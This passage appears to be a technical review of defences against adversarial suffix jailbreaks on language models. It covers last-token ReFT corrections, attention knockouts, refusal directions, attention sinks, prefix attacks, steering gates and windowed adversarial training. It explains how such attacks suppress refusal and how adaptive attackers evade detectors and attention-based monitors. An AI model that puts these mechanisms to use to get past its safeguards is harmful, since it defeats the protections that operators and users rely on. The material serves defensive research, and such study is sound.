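These two effects cancel only if W_V Δ points exactly along the line between v_t and o_T and has the right length. Otherwise, the output stays the same only if Δ produces neither effect. Values in the models discussed here typically have around a hundred dimensions, so a perturbation that changes the value at t will nearly always miss that line and change the output.

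The heading of Theorem 1 is therefore justified even for heads in which κ exceeds γ. Because those measurements are missing, we don't know how much gets through, but the factor α_{T,t} means that very little may get through at positions T hardly attends to.

### Reusing a correction trained at the last token

A developer who has trained a correction at T might simply apply it at earlier positions as well. He and colleagues argue in Proposition 1 that this need not work. They consider a ReFT correction Φ, with parameters R, W and b, trained to restore the hidden state at T after the worst perturbation up to a given size. At an earlier position with clean state h_t and attacked state h̃_t = h_t + Δ_t, the average squared error after the correction is

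E‖Φ(h̃_t) − h_t‖² = E‖(I − RᵀR) Δ_t‖² + E‖Rᵀ(W h̃_t + b − R h_t)‖²

Here E is an average over inputs, and I − RᵀR keeps only the part of a vector outside the subspace that the correction can edit. The correction leaves any part of the perturbation outside this subspace unchanged, and it may set the wrong target within the subspace. These two errors are perpendicular, so their squares add by Pythagoras' theorem.

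The earlier rank-1 correction copies the second of three numbers into the first. If these two are always equal in clean states at T, the correction repairs any attack on the first number there. But suppose the clean state at an earlier position is (5, 2, −1), where the first two numbers differ, and an attack changes it to (9, 2, 2). The correction returns (2, 2, 2). The last number is off by 3 because it lies outside the subspace, and the first is off by 3 because the learned target is wrong at this position. The squared error is 9 + 9 = 18, compared with 25 without the correction. If there were no attack, the same correction would damage the clean state by changing it from (5, 2, −1) to (2, 2, −1).

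The proposition identifies where errors would come from but doesn't prove that they are large. Its proof is algebra that doesn't use the fact that the correction was trained at T, so the same equation holds for a correction trained at every position, or not trained at all. Whether a correction transfers depends on whether attacks push different positions in similar directions and whether clean states at those positions follow the same patterns. He and colleagues report no experiment in which they train a correction at T and apply it elsewhere.

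The proposition's training condition is also too weak to single out a useful correction. Unless the rank equals the full dimension of the hidden state, some perturbation of the maximum size ε lies entirely outside the subspace, where the correction can't reduce it, so the worst-case error is never below ε. A correction that does nothing (W = R and b = 0) has a worst-case error of ε, so it counts as optimal. This problem doesn't affect the experiments, which trained the corrections on classification loss instead of on restoring hidden states.

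### From one attention output to the label

Theorem 1 covers only the output of one head in one layer. He and colleagues write that including several heads only changes the constants. That is straightforward for an upper bound, but a lower bound needs an extra condition. The layer joins the outputs of its heads into one vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. If the matrix is invertible, changes in different heads can't cancel completely, but the matrix can still shrink the combined change by an amount that He and colleagues don't estimate.

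The feed-forward network at T then processes the altered state, and every later layer can amplify or offset the change. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such offsetting in Pythia-1B and other models, based on replacing the output of one head at a time and measuring the effect on the score of the correct next word. For many heads in later layers, the score fell by less than the head's own contribution because later components compensated for the loss, though usually only in part.

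Barbero and colleagues prove a theorem for the whole network that gives an upper bound on how strongly a small change to one token's input vector can affect another token at the top layer. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each possible route between the two tokens, then adds up the results. It omits the effect of changes in the attention weights themselves. When the team changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much less with the usual start marker in place than without it. Attention to the first token thus seems to reduce how much a change affects other tokens, but an upper bound can't establish that any minimum effect gets through.

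Even a guaranteed change in the final hidden state would not guarantee a new label. A two-class head computes one score per class and picks the higher. If the correct class leads by 2 points, the attack must shift the difference by more than 2, and only the part of the change that lies along one direction affects that difference. Theorem 1 bounds the length of a change but not its direction, so a large change may not flip the label, even in a close decision that a small change in the right direction would flip.

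Models often produce the right answer from altered hidden states. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions for five chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models still answered many of the damaged questions correctly, though fewer as the damage increased. Garg and Beck also trained a small transformer on number sequences. The angle between its hidden state at the last position and the clean version of that state predicted quite well whether the model would recover. In the chat models, a trained probe could find information in the full hidden state that the angle didn't capture.

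The damage in those experiments was random, but an attacker who searches against the defended model selects for leakage that points in a harmful direction and persists through the later layers.

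## What experiments on attacked chat models show

Theorem 1 does not determine how much adversarial influence reaches the end of the prompt in a real model. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked its route there and checked whether the attack still worked. They tested 1,000 successful GCG attacks, mainly on Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from 2024.

### Blocking attention to the suffix

Each prompt contained a harmful request, then the suffix, then the template tokens. Gemma2-2B has five template tokens between the user's text and the reply, and the last is at T. The attention knockout stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix in all 26 layers, and the attacks almost always failed.

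Part of this result follows from how attention works. When the template tokens can't attend to the suffix, they can draw only on clean text and each other, so their states are nearly what they would be without the suffix. The model then predicts the first token of its reply much as it would without the attack, so it starts to refuse if it normally refuses the request.

The knockout didn't stop the reply's own tokens from attending to the suffix, so the suffix could still have made the model comply after the first word. It almost never did. But a model that has begun to refuse tends to keep refusing, so the suffix may have failed only because of the reply's first few words.

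Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by keeping the knockout in place and supplying the start of an affirmative reply. If a suffix only made the model start by agreeing, the attack should have succeeded with that start supplied, despite the knockout. They measured a flip rate, the share of a suffix's successful attacks that the knockout turned into failures. Even with the opening supplied, most suffixes had a flip rate above 0.6.

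The template tokens therefore contribute more to the attack than the choice of opening words, which makes sense because every token of the reply can attend back to them. But for a suffix with a flip rate of 0.6, four in ten attacks still succeeded. In those cases, the template tokens held nothing from the suffix, yet the model complied once its reply had begun with agreement. An attacker who controls only the prompt can't write that opening directly, but the result shows that clean hidden states at the end of the prompt don't always keep the reply safe.

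### Copying attention outputs into a failed attack

The knockout shows that successful attacks need this route. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether the information it carries is enough to make an attack work. For each of 300 pairs of one successful and one failed attack, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens, at all layers, from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

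Here too, the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply were certain to match those of the successful run, because the template tokens receive information from the rest of the prompt only through attention outputs. Copying all 130 of those outputs (five positions times 26 layers) from the successful run makes the hidden states at the template tokens identical to that run's.

The experiment also shows that the rest of the reply usually complied. Its tokens were attending to a prompt whose suffix had failed, but in most cases this didn't bring the refusal back. It may have done so in the minority of pairs where the attack still failed, though some of those may be scoring errors.

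Neither experiment separates the value path from the attention-weight path. The knockout blocks both at once, and an attention output combines both. Separating them would require keeping the attention weights from the failed run and copying only the value vectors, or the reverse.

### How much of the update comes from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues define a dominance score to measure how heavily an attack uses the route, which cutting the route doesn't show. The score measures how much of the attention update at the template tokens comes from one part of the prompt, such as the suffix.

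Such a measure is possible because the update is a sum with one term for each token that T can attend to:

a(T, l) = Σ_t c_t

Here c_t adds up, over all the heads, the attention weight on position t times the value there, converted to the size of the hidden state. The contribution of the suffix is the sum of its own terms. One simple way to turn this into a share is to measure how far the contribution points in the direction of the whole update:

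share of S = (Σ_{t in S} c_t) · a / ‖a‖²

The shares of all parts of the prompt add up to 1, but a single share can be negative or greater than 1. In the strong attack on the four-position example, positions 2 and 3 together contribute 0.7 to an output of 0.5, a share of 1.4. Position 1 contributes −0.2, a share of −0.4, because its content points in the opposite direction. Attention weights alone would give 70% to positions 2 and 3, 20% to position 1, and 10% to position 4, even though position 4 has a value of zero and contributes nothing.

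Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the text they were compared with. More universal suffixes, meaning those that succeed on a wider range of harmful requests, including ones the attacker never used in the search, also tended to have higher dominance. The correlation at layer 20 was 0.55.

A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality between suffixes (0.55 squared is roughly 0.3). Most of the variation therefore has other sources, perhaps including the content that each suffix moves. The correlation also doesn't prove that dominance causes universality, though the same paper reports that suppressing the suffix's hold on attention at least halved attack success.

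Layer 20 is more than three quarters of the way up a 26-layer model. If the suffix's contribution at that layer matters to the attack, a correction at T a quarter of the way up, where He and colleagues placed theirs in Llama, would come too early to remove it. The correlation is only weak evidence for this, because a suffix that dominates at layer 20 may also have dominated at layer 5 and had its effect there.

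### The refusal signal

An earlier line of work had looked at what suffixes do to the model's decision to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the hidden states in each group, separately for every layer and every template token after the instruction. Subtracting one average from the other gave a candidate direction for each layer and position:

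r = (mean hidden state on harmful instructions) − (mean hidden state on harmless ones)

They then tested the candidate directions and kept the one that best controlled refusal. When they removed this direction from the hidden states, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

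Arditi and colleagues used this direction to study one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. When a request is harmful, the final token's hidden state normally points strongly along the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix largely removed this signal, while a random suffix of the same length left it in place. Without the attack, the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the final token attended mainly to the instruction. With the suffix present, their attention shifted from the instruction to the suffix, and they wrote much less of the refusal signal.

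This is the simplest form of the attention-weight path. The instruction's hidden states are unchanged and still contain whatever marks the request as harmful, but the heads that would pass this information to T attend elsewhere. In the four-position example, if a negative output stands for refusal, this corresponds to the step where position 1 loses half its weight and its contribution shrinks from −0.4 to −0.2.

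The authors call the suffix analysis preliminary, and one suffix on one small model can't establish a general rule. They observed the eight heads without intervening on them, so the shift in attention could be one of several things that suppressed refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues later intervened with knockout experiments on far more attacks, but they cut the suffix off from every head rather than from these eight alone.

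### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws far more attention than others. The first token of the input is often a sink, as are punctuation and template tokens. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks, across several models and several kinds of suffix attack.

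The paper's main evidence comes from an intervention on the suffix's sinks. Amplifying their influence increased attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. The first figure must be relative to the starting rate, since no success rate can rise by 276 percentage points. A 276% increase multiplies the rate by 3.76, so that attack originally succeeded on at most 27% of requests. If the second figure is also relative, an attack that worked on half of all requests would have dropped to 8%. The reduction is more informative for a defender because it suggests that some attacks depend heavily on a few tokens.

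A head can attend heavily to an ordinary sink at the start of the prompt while moving little content to T. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that the suffix's sinks, by contrast, change the hidden state along the refusal direction, and that these changes add up from layer to layer until they suppress the refusal signal. The heads that Arditi and colleagues studied wrote less of this signal because they attended less to the instruction. The suffix's sinks also bring in content that counteracts the signal, like the positive values at positions 2 and 3 in the four-position example. The two effects can easily occur together because attention weights sum to 1, so more attention to the suffix leaves less for the rest of the prompt.

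Because the sinks weaken the refusal signal gradually across layers, they can weaken it again after a defence at one layer has fully restored it at T. Whether enough layers remain for this depends on the model and the attack. Still, a single early correction is least likely to last when the weakening accumulates across layers.

### Adversarial text at the start of the prompt

All these results concern suffixes. *Beyond Suffixes* compared suffixes with prefixes. It ran GCG on 100 harmful requests against five chat models of about seven billion parameters, once with the adversarial tokens at the end of the user's text and once with them at the start. GPT-4 judged the replies.

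| Model | Success with adversarial text first | Success with adversarial text last |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

With 100 requests per model, the gaps for DeepSeek, Llama and Vicuna could be due to chance. The suffix worked better on Mistral, by a margin too large for chance, while the prefix worked better on Qwen. Adversarial text at the start of a chat prompt can evidently work about as well as text at the end, even though the whole request is between it and the template tokens. Against He and colleagues' undefended film-review classifier, adversarial tokens at the start worked far less often than tokens at the end. The reviews were long, whereas the harmful requests in this dataset are typically a single sentence, so distance may account for part of the difference.

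The authors then measured attention in successful attacks. They averaged the attention weights from the tokens of the target reply (the agreeing sentence GCG tries to elicit) to the adversarial tokens, and did the same for the request tokens. In the suffix attacks on Llama, the adversarial tokens received more attention in the later layers, which agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' findings. In the prefix attacks, the request received more attention than the adversarial tokens at most layers, and the attacks succeeded anyway. The other models showed the same trend.

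The success of these prefix attacks shows that attention weight does not measure influence. Token order may explain why. A prefix comes before the request, so unlike a suffix, it alters the hidden states of the whole request. When the reply's tokens attend to the request in the later layers, they receive information that the attack has altered. An attention plot counts this as attention to the request, although some of the information came from the prefix. The somewhat higher attention to adversarial prefixes in the earlier layers fits this account, but *Beyond Suffixes* does not test it. A knockout that stopped the request's tokens from attending to the prefix would test it.

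A dominance score would have the same limitation. It accounts for content as well as attention, but it still assigns each contribution to the token that T read it from, even if the content came from an earlier token. This matters little for a suffix, because only the template tokens come after it and could pass its content on, whereas every word of the request can pass on the content of a prefix.

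Averaging over tokens can also mislead, because it can hide the concentrated attention that the work on sinks describes. Suppose an adversarial text has 20 tokens, and one of them is a sink that receives 30% of the attention while the others receive none. The average weight is 1.5%. If the request has 12 tokens with 2% each, its average is higher, even though it receives only 24% of the attention in total.

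Attention weight alone therefore doesn't measure how much an adversarial token influences the output. It leaves out what the token contributes and any influence that travels through other tokens. *Beyond Suffixes* reaches a similar view and suggests combining attention with measures of the model's internal workings, such as the refusal direction. In practice, a low reading can mislead a defender. A monitor that raises an alarm when user text draws unusual attention at T might catch many GCG suffixes but miss a prefix attack that works just as well.

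### Studying the last position and defending it

Ben-Tov and colleagues say their result justifies studying the last position before the reply, while He and colleagues prove that defending that position alone is insufficient. Both can be right because the claims concern different interventions.

In the chat experiments, the intervention covered all the template tokens at every layer, so it controlled everything that T received from the suffix. The theorem concerns a defence that corrects one position at one layer. In Gemma2-2B, such a defence would correct a single hidden state, whereas the patching experiment replaced 130 attention outputs. The success of the larger intervention does not show whether the smaller one would work.

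Observing an attack is also easier than stopping it. A researcher can tell whether a suffix has suppressed refusal if the effect shows up at T, and one reading at a well-chosen layer may reveal it. A defence has to prevent the effect from returning afterwards. Arditi and colleagues, for example, took each candidate direction from one position at one layer, but to remove it they edited every position at every layer. To add it, they edited every position at a single layer.

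The comparison is even harder because the classifiers of He and colleagues have no template tokens, so a knockout between the suffix and the tokens after it has no equivalent in them.

A more direct test of the single-point defence on a chat model would start from a successful attack and replace only the hidden state at T, at one layer, with its value from a run without the attack. If the replacement were at a low layer, T would still attend to the suffix and the four altered template tokens before it in every later layer. A replacement at the top layer would guarantee a clean first token for the reply, but the tokens after it would still attend to everything the attack had changed, including the lower-layer states at T. Only the new first token would then counteract the attack.

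## Why the choice of layer matters

A developer who corrects only position T must also choose a layer. At an early layer, the attack has changed T little, but T still attends to uncorrected positions in many later layers. At a late layer, few such layers remain, but the attack has already been able to alter T through most of the model.

The invented numbers below show the trade-off in a 24-layer model. T takes in one unit of adversarial influence per layer, and a correction at a later layer removes a smaller share of the influence that has built up.

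| Correction after layer | Absorbed by then | Share removed | Left after correction | Arrives later | Total at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 90% | 0.4 | 20 | 20.4 |
| 12 | 12 | 75% | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 40% | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 24 | 24 | 20% | 19.2 | 0 | 19.2 |

Layer 12 does best, although 15 of the 24 units still get through. If the correction were exact at every layer, the totals would be 20, 12, 4 and 0, and the last layer would be best. Late placement is therefore bad only if repair gets harder with depth. A defence that also corrects the adversarial positions before T reduces what reaches T in later layers, which removes most of the disadvantage of early placement.

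### The layer comparison on film reviews

He and colleagues compared corrections at early, middle and late layers of the film-review classifier built on Pythia-1.4B. Each correction covered the last 20 positions, which included the whole ten-token suffix. GCG's success rate was "much higher" with the late correction than with the early or middle one. Random suffixes showed the same trend at lower success rates. A 20-position correction at layer 12 of this 24-layer model cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 26%. Accuracy on unattacked reviews stayed high at all three depths, so damage to the classifier doesn't explain why the late correction was less effective.

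Their explanation is that the perturbation has passed through many layers by the time it reaches the end, so a low-rank correction is less able to remove it reliably. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it directly.

No attention step follows a correction at the last layer, so nothing can leak into T afterwards and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. If a defence fails there, it fails because it didn't repair T.

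At the last layer, a 20-position defence is equivalent to defending T alone, because the head doesn't use the other 19 corrected positions. More generally, corrections at earlier positions have fewer chances to help as the defence moves to later layers, so keeping the window at 20 doesn't keep the strength of the defence constant.

The algebra of ReFT adds another limit. The difference between the head's two scores has the form g · h + c, where g is a fixed vector and c a constant. If a ReFT correction Φ acts on h first, the difference becomes

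g · Φ(h) + c = g · h + (Rg) · (Wh + b − Rh) + c

Every term on the right is either constant or linear in h, so if we ignore the normalisation step that many models apply before the head, training the correction is equivalent to training a new linear head on the same final states. Rank 64 adds nothing over rank 1 here, because W and b can already produce any linear score if the single row of R points along g.

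So if the late placement was the last layer, low rank did not limit the defence. More likely, a linear readout could not recover the right label from the attacked states, or training did not find one that could. Raising the rank would distinguish this explanation from the one He and colleagues give. It should improve the defence if the rank was too low, as they suggest, but at the last layer it should make almost no difference.

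A sweep over layers could separate poor repair from later leakage. The first step would be to restore the state at T exactly, one layer at a time, as in the test suggested above for chat models. Any wrong labels that remain would come from leakage. The second step would be to use a trained correction at T instead, and any additional errors would come from imperfect repair. If He and colleagues are right, the errors from poor repair should grow with depth.

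Such a sweep would also have to keep constant the layer at which training perturbs the hidden states. For their main Pythia results on film reviews, He and colleagues perturbed layer 4 and corrected layer 12, but for Qwen-2.5-3B, and for Pythia on their other two datasets, they perturbed and corrected the same layer. If both layers move later together, a late defence trains only on artificial damage to late states, which may be very different from the damage a real suffix causes there.

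Their chosen settings also don't suggest a single best depth. They corrected layer 8 of 32 in Llama, the halfway layer in Pythia and Qwen on film reviews, and layer 18 of 24 in Pythia on PasswordMatch.

He and colleagues see a matching pattern in another part of their method. To reduce the compute needed for training, they compute the training attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed. They use an importance score to choose which neurons to keep, and more of those neurons are in early and middle layers. This is weaker support than it seems, because last-layer scores would tend to be low even without any attack, and He and colleagues did compute the scores on unattacked inputs. The score sums, over all positions, the size of each neuron's activation times its effect on the loss. In the last layer, only neurons at T can affect the loss, so every other position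 contributes zero.

### Where jailbreaks move the final token

Evidence from a chat model also favours the lower part of the network. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined the last token's hidden state in Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer model, for more than 32,000 prompts. The prompts were a mix of harmless prompts, harmful requests, and harmful requests disguised by one of seven jailbreak methods, including GCG.

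Plain harmful requests formed a cluster at each layer. Jailbreak prompts fell outside that cluster from the low layers onwards, and the shift was largest in the low and middle layers. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the low, middle or deep layers were responsible. Gao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples, typically about 100 prompts, and show that the apparent boundary between harmless and harmful prompts changes as the sample grows.

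Gao and colleagues also moved the hidden states of harmful requests a distance r in a random direction and checked whether the model still refused. Without a shift, it refused more than 99% of the time. At the lowest layer, refusals dropped most sharply between r = 10 and r = 20, and in deeper layers the sharpest drop came at larger distances. They conclude that the region where the model recognises harm, which they call the safety boundary, is narrowest in the low layers.

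Part of that growth may occur because hidden states usually get longer with depth, as every layer adds to them. A shift of 15 is large relative to a short vector but may barely change a long one. Dividing r by the typical length at each layer would show how much of the growth remains. Random directions also don't represent attacks well, because an attack can reach the same outcome with a much smaller shift in a well-chosen direction.

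The defence they built, Activation Boundary Defense, pulls extreme coordinates of the hidden state back towards the layer's average μ:

x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a coordinate of 0.5 becomes 0.49, while a coordinate of 6 becomes 1.99. The layers and the values of α and β were chosen by an automated search that favoured using few layers. In this search, low and middle layers had the greatest impact. The defence stopped over 98% of attacks on average and lowered general performance by less than 2%.

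These findings agree with those of He and colleagues about depth, but the two defences differ in almost everything else. One squeezes coordinates at several selected layers of a chat model, and the other trains a low-rank correction for a window of positions in a classifier. Neither comparison varies the layer of a correction applied only at T. A large early shift at T doesn't rule out a contribution from later layers, and the dominance scores on Gemma2-2B are weak evidence of one.

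### How later layers undo a change

Even if T received nothing more from the adversarial text, later layers might not preserve a correction, because later components tend to compensate for a missing one (self-repair). In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer at a time while models recalled facts, and found that another attention layer made up for some of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's leading prediction.

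*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* identifies two mechanisms of self-repair. One is the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard length. Suppose the state has a component of 3 towards the right answer and 4 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the answer component 3/5, or 0.6. Removing a head that contributed 1 to each component leaves (2, 3), which has a length of about 3.6, so the rescaled answer component is about 0.55. If the state were still divided by 5, that component would be 0.4.

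The other mechanism relies on a small number of neurons that normally lower the score of a prediction. When an earlier component raises that score less, these neurons also lower it less, which offsets part of the drop. The size of this repair varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original drop.

A defence that deletes an adversarial contribution from T could trigger the same self-repair, which would restore part of that contribution. But self-repair could also help the defender by restoring a refusal signal that the attack had weakened. Both studies removed components while models processed ordinary text, so they don't establish which effect is larger under attack.

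In self-repair, later components change what they do because something is missing, whereas in leakage they read the adversarial text again, as they would have done anyway. McGrath and colleagues found that removing one layer affects only a few of the layers after it. If an attack writes to T from many layers, most of them may keep doing so after a correction at one layer.

This explains why Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every position and layer but added it at only one layer. If they had removed it only once, any later layer could have written it again, and any unedited position could have passed it to T. A vector added at one layer stays in the state unless something later cancels it.

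Adding extra refusal signal can therefore offset reductions made by later layers, which repair can't do. Suppose a suffix makes each of four later layers subtract 1 from that signal at T. If the defender only restores the signal to its clean value at the layer before them, it will still be 4 too low at the final layer. Adding an extra 4 at that same layer offsets all four subtractions in advance. But the defender has to guess the amount, and adding the same amount on a harmless prompt may cause a needless refusal.

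Redundancy between layers also makes it harder to find out when a suffix acts. If a researcher stops T from attending to the suffix only at layer 10, T can get the same content at layer 11. An attack that still works after this change may still depend on content that T can get at several layers. Blocking several adjacent layers at once, such as 8 to 12, and repeating the test on successively later ranges gives more reliable results.

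A defender learns most from blocking attention over a range of layers that starts at layer 1. In a chat model, stopping all the template tokens from attending to the suffix at layers 1 to l keeps their states nearly clean through layer l, which approximates successfully repairing all of them at that layer. If the attack still works, their attention to the suffix above layer l is enough by itself, and correcting T alone at layer l would very probably fail too. The knockout on Gemma2-2B covered every layer at once, so it doesn't show which layers the attack depends on.

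### Steering at one layer and at several

Steering defences add a vector to the hidden states to make a chat model more likely to refuse. If later layers can undo a change made at one layer, steering at several layers should work better, but recent comparisons don't isolate that effect.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares several steering defences on seven chat models, always at layer 14. That choice comes from an earlier setup for Mistral-7B, and the paper did not test other layers. Layer 14 is halfway up the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B but less than a third of the way up the 48-layer Gemma-3-12B. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) includes among its baselines a one-layer method that adds a fixed shift and an all-layer method that learns a separate linear map for each layer. A difference between their results could therefore come from the kind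 of edit instead of the number of layers.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested a selective gate that acts at several layers, eight in their main experiments. A detector reads the prompt once. If it finds the prompt harmful, the gate adds a refusal vector to the output of each chosen layer for the whole reply:

y(t, l) → y(t, l) + α u(l)

Here y(t, l) is what layer l is about to add to the hidden state at position t, u(l) is that layer's refusal direction, and α is the strength. If the detector doesn't fire, the model runs unchanged.

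The most closely studied model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, has no attention and carries earlier text forward in a running state that it updates at each token, so adversarial text can still influence later positions. The gate also worked on two transformers against prefix injection, an attack that supplies an affirmative opening.

| Model and attack | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|
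| Falcon-Mamba, prefix injection | 98% | 5% |
| Falcon-Mamba, fictional framing | 87% | 16.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba, persona roleplay | 81.5% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B, prefix injection | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prefix injection | 25% | 0% |

Persona roleplay is the closest comparison available between pushing at one layer and at several. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with the refusal push at a single layer of Falcon-Mamba, against 30% with the multi-layer gate. These figures come from different experiments, and the gap is small enough to be chance. Several pushes also add up in the hidden state, so a fair comparison would keep the total push the same.

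The choice of directions mattered more. A single-layer version that strengthened refusal and suppressed the direction associated with the adopted persona cut the attack's success rate to 17.5%. On Mistral, strengthening only refusal at several layers raised the roleplay attack's success rate from 63.5% to 78%.

In Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with Mamba-style layers, steering a group of early Mamba layers cut the success rate of prefix injection from 27.5% to 5%. Applying the same method to a group of middle layers steered the model too strongly, and the success rate rose to 40%, although the sample was small. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore select the layers and the steering strength separately for each model, so a general rule about using early or middle layers is hard to defend.

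The evaluation also included attackers who knew about the defence. On Falcon-Mamba, suffixes were optimised against the gated system. The detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and the attack succeeded on 1% of them, down from 15% without the defence. In a separate test, the suffix search targeted the deployed combination of detector and gate, and attack success rose from 3.7% to 15.3%.

The attacker made these gains by evading the detector. When Bosco and Srinivasan applied the push to every prompt, leaving no detector to evade, the GCG attack against it failed. But on Falcon-Mamba, the always-on push also made the model refuse 86% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 12% for the selective gate.

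The steering added no protection beyond the detector's. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the gate with a rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires, and both stopped the same number of attacks. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the gate refused 46.3% and the fixed rule refused 47.5%.

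## What a defence over a window of positions must cover

Below the top layer, correcting only position T leaves the attack's changes at earlier positions in place. He et al. therefore apply one shared ReFT correction to a suffix window, the last L positions of the input. A window that ends at T and includes the first altered position covers every position the attack can affect. But a fixed-length window may start after the first altered position, and the correction may not repair the states inside the window well.

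### An upper limit on leakage

Theorem 2 deals with a window that does reach back far enough. It assumes that the attack has altered hidden states only inside the window, and that the shared correction brings every position there to within a distance ε of its clean state. Let B_Q, B_K and B_V be upper limits on how much the head's query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector. In the layer after the correction, the head's output at T then satisfies

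‖ô_T − o_T‖ ≤ ε (B_V + M_V L_α (B_Q + L · B_K))

As in Corollary 1, M_V is the greatest length of any value vector in the defended run, and L_α limits how much the attention weights change when the query and keys change. This result is an upper bound on the leakage past a window defence, and the bound is zero if the repair is exact. Theorem 1 instead gave a lower bound, for a defence of the last token only.

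The proof uses the same split into a value path and an attention-weight path. Every repaired state is off by at most ε, so the query is off by at most B_Q ε, each key in the window by at most B_K ε, and each value in the window by at most B_V ε. Keys and values before the window are clean. The value path averages the value errors with weights that sum to 1, so it contributes at most B_V ε. In the attention-weight path, the query and L key errors sum to at most ε (B_Q + L · B_K). Multiplying this sum by L_α bounds the total change in the weights, and then multiplying by M_V bounds the resulting change in the output.

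In the four-position example, suppose a correction removes 90% of the attack's displacement at positions 2 and 3. Their values are then 0.1 instead of 1, and their scores are 0.125 instead of 1.25. The output is −0.34, compared with −0.4 without the attack. The attack now changes the output by 0.06, compared with 0.9 when only position 4 was restored.

The theorem's bound for this case is 0.29 with a window of three positions. It would be 1.35 with a window of twenty in a longer prompt, although the extra positions might need no repair. The bound loosens as the window grows because the proof adds up the key errors at all L positions, as if each could move the attention weights by the full amount.

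Attention is less sensitive than that. If no score changes by more than x, the weights change by a total of at most x, however many scores have changed. For a small change, each weight shifts by its own size times the gap between its score's change and the weighted average change. The total shift is therefore the weighted average of those gaps, which can't exceed x. A large change is a series of small ones, so the same limit applies. This removes L from the bound, and the limit in the example becomes 0.225 for a window of any length. A longer window therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, provided the repair stays equally good at every position.

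That condition is hard to meet because it applies to every position in the window, including those the attack never touched. The correction must therefore leave clean states nearly unchanged, and a longer window has more positions that it could damage. The correction's rank also limits how small ε can be. ε must be at least as large as the part of the attack's displacement that lies outside the directions the correction can edit.

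He and colleagues never measure ε. They train the correction to produce the right label, which may be possible without bringing the hidden states close to their clean values. So although Theorem 2 explains why a window could work, good test results don't confirm that it works by restoring the states.

The theorem also covers only one head in one layer. Extending it to higher layers is easier than extending Theorem 1, because upper limits on the error can be chained. If every position in the window is nearly clean after one layer, each is still fairly clean after the next. But the error may grow from layer to layer. If it could double at each one, it could grow about 4,000-fold over the 12 layers above the correction in the Pythia film-review classifier.

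### One step of training

He and colleagues call their method LAT-ReFT. They start with a classifier they have already trained on ordinary text and freeze its weights. Each training step then computes the loss on a batch of unattacked inputs with the current correction in place.

The trainer then simulates an attack by perturbing the hidden states at the last L positions at one layer, which must be no higher than the layer of the correction. It searches for a harmful perturbation in eight gradient steps, as in ordinary latent adversarial training, but runs them on the pruned copy of the model to save computation.

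The trainer then inserts the finished perturbation into the full model, with the correction active, and computes the loss again. It adds the two losses and updates only R, W and b.

This takes an estimated 29.6% less computation per step, on average, than latent adversarial training of all the weights. On Pythia-1.4B, a step took 0.44 seconds instead of 0.65, and peak memory fell from 25 to 11 gigabytes.

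### One position against twenty

The most direct test of window length used the Pythia-1.4B film-review classifier, with the correction at layer 12. The GCG attack added ten tokens to the end of each of 100 reviews. It succeeded on 97% of them without a defence, 61% when the correction covered only the last position, and 26% when it covered the last twenty.

For a rate p measured on n examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 examples, it is about 4.9 percentage points at 61% and 4.4 at 26%. The actual n is slightly lower because the rate leaves out reviews that the classifier already got wrong. The 35-point gap between correcting one position and twenty has a standard error of about 6.6 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 22 to 48 points. The drop from 97% to 61% is just as clear. Correcting one position helps a good deal but leaves most attacks working. Chance in the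 choice of reviews can't explain either result. These ranges don't include the variation between training runs, which He and colleagues don't report.

Random suffixes succeeded on 73% of reviews when the model had no defence, but on few when it had one, almost regardless of the window's length. A developer who had tested only random suffixes might have concluded that defending the last position was enough. The weakness appeared when GCG searched for suffixes against the defended model.

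The comparison changes two things at once, because He and colleagues use the same set of positions to define where the correction acts and where training perturbs the hidden states. With a window of one, the correction at T was never trained on perturbations from earlier positions. The 61% figure therefore reflects last-token training and last-token correction together. If training had perturbed twenty positions while still correcting only T, the correction might have learned to compensate for some of the earlier positions' influence and done somewhat better.

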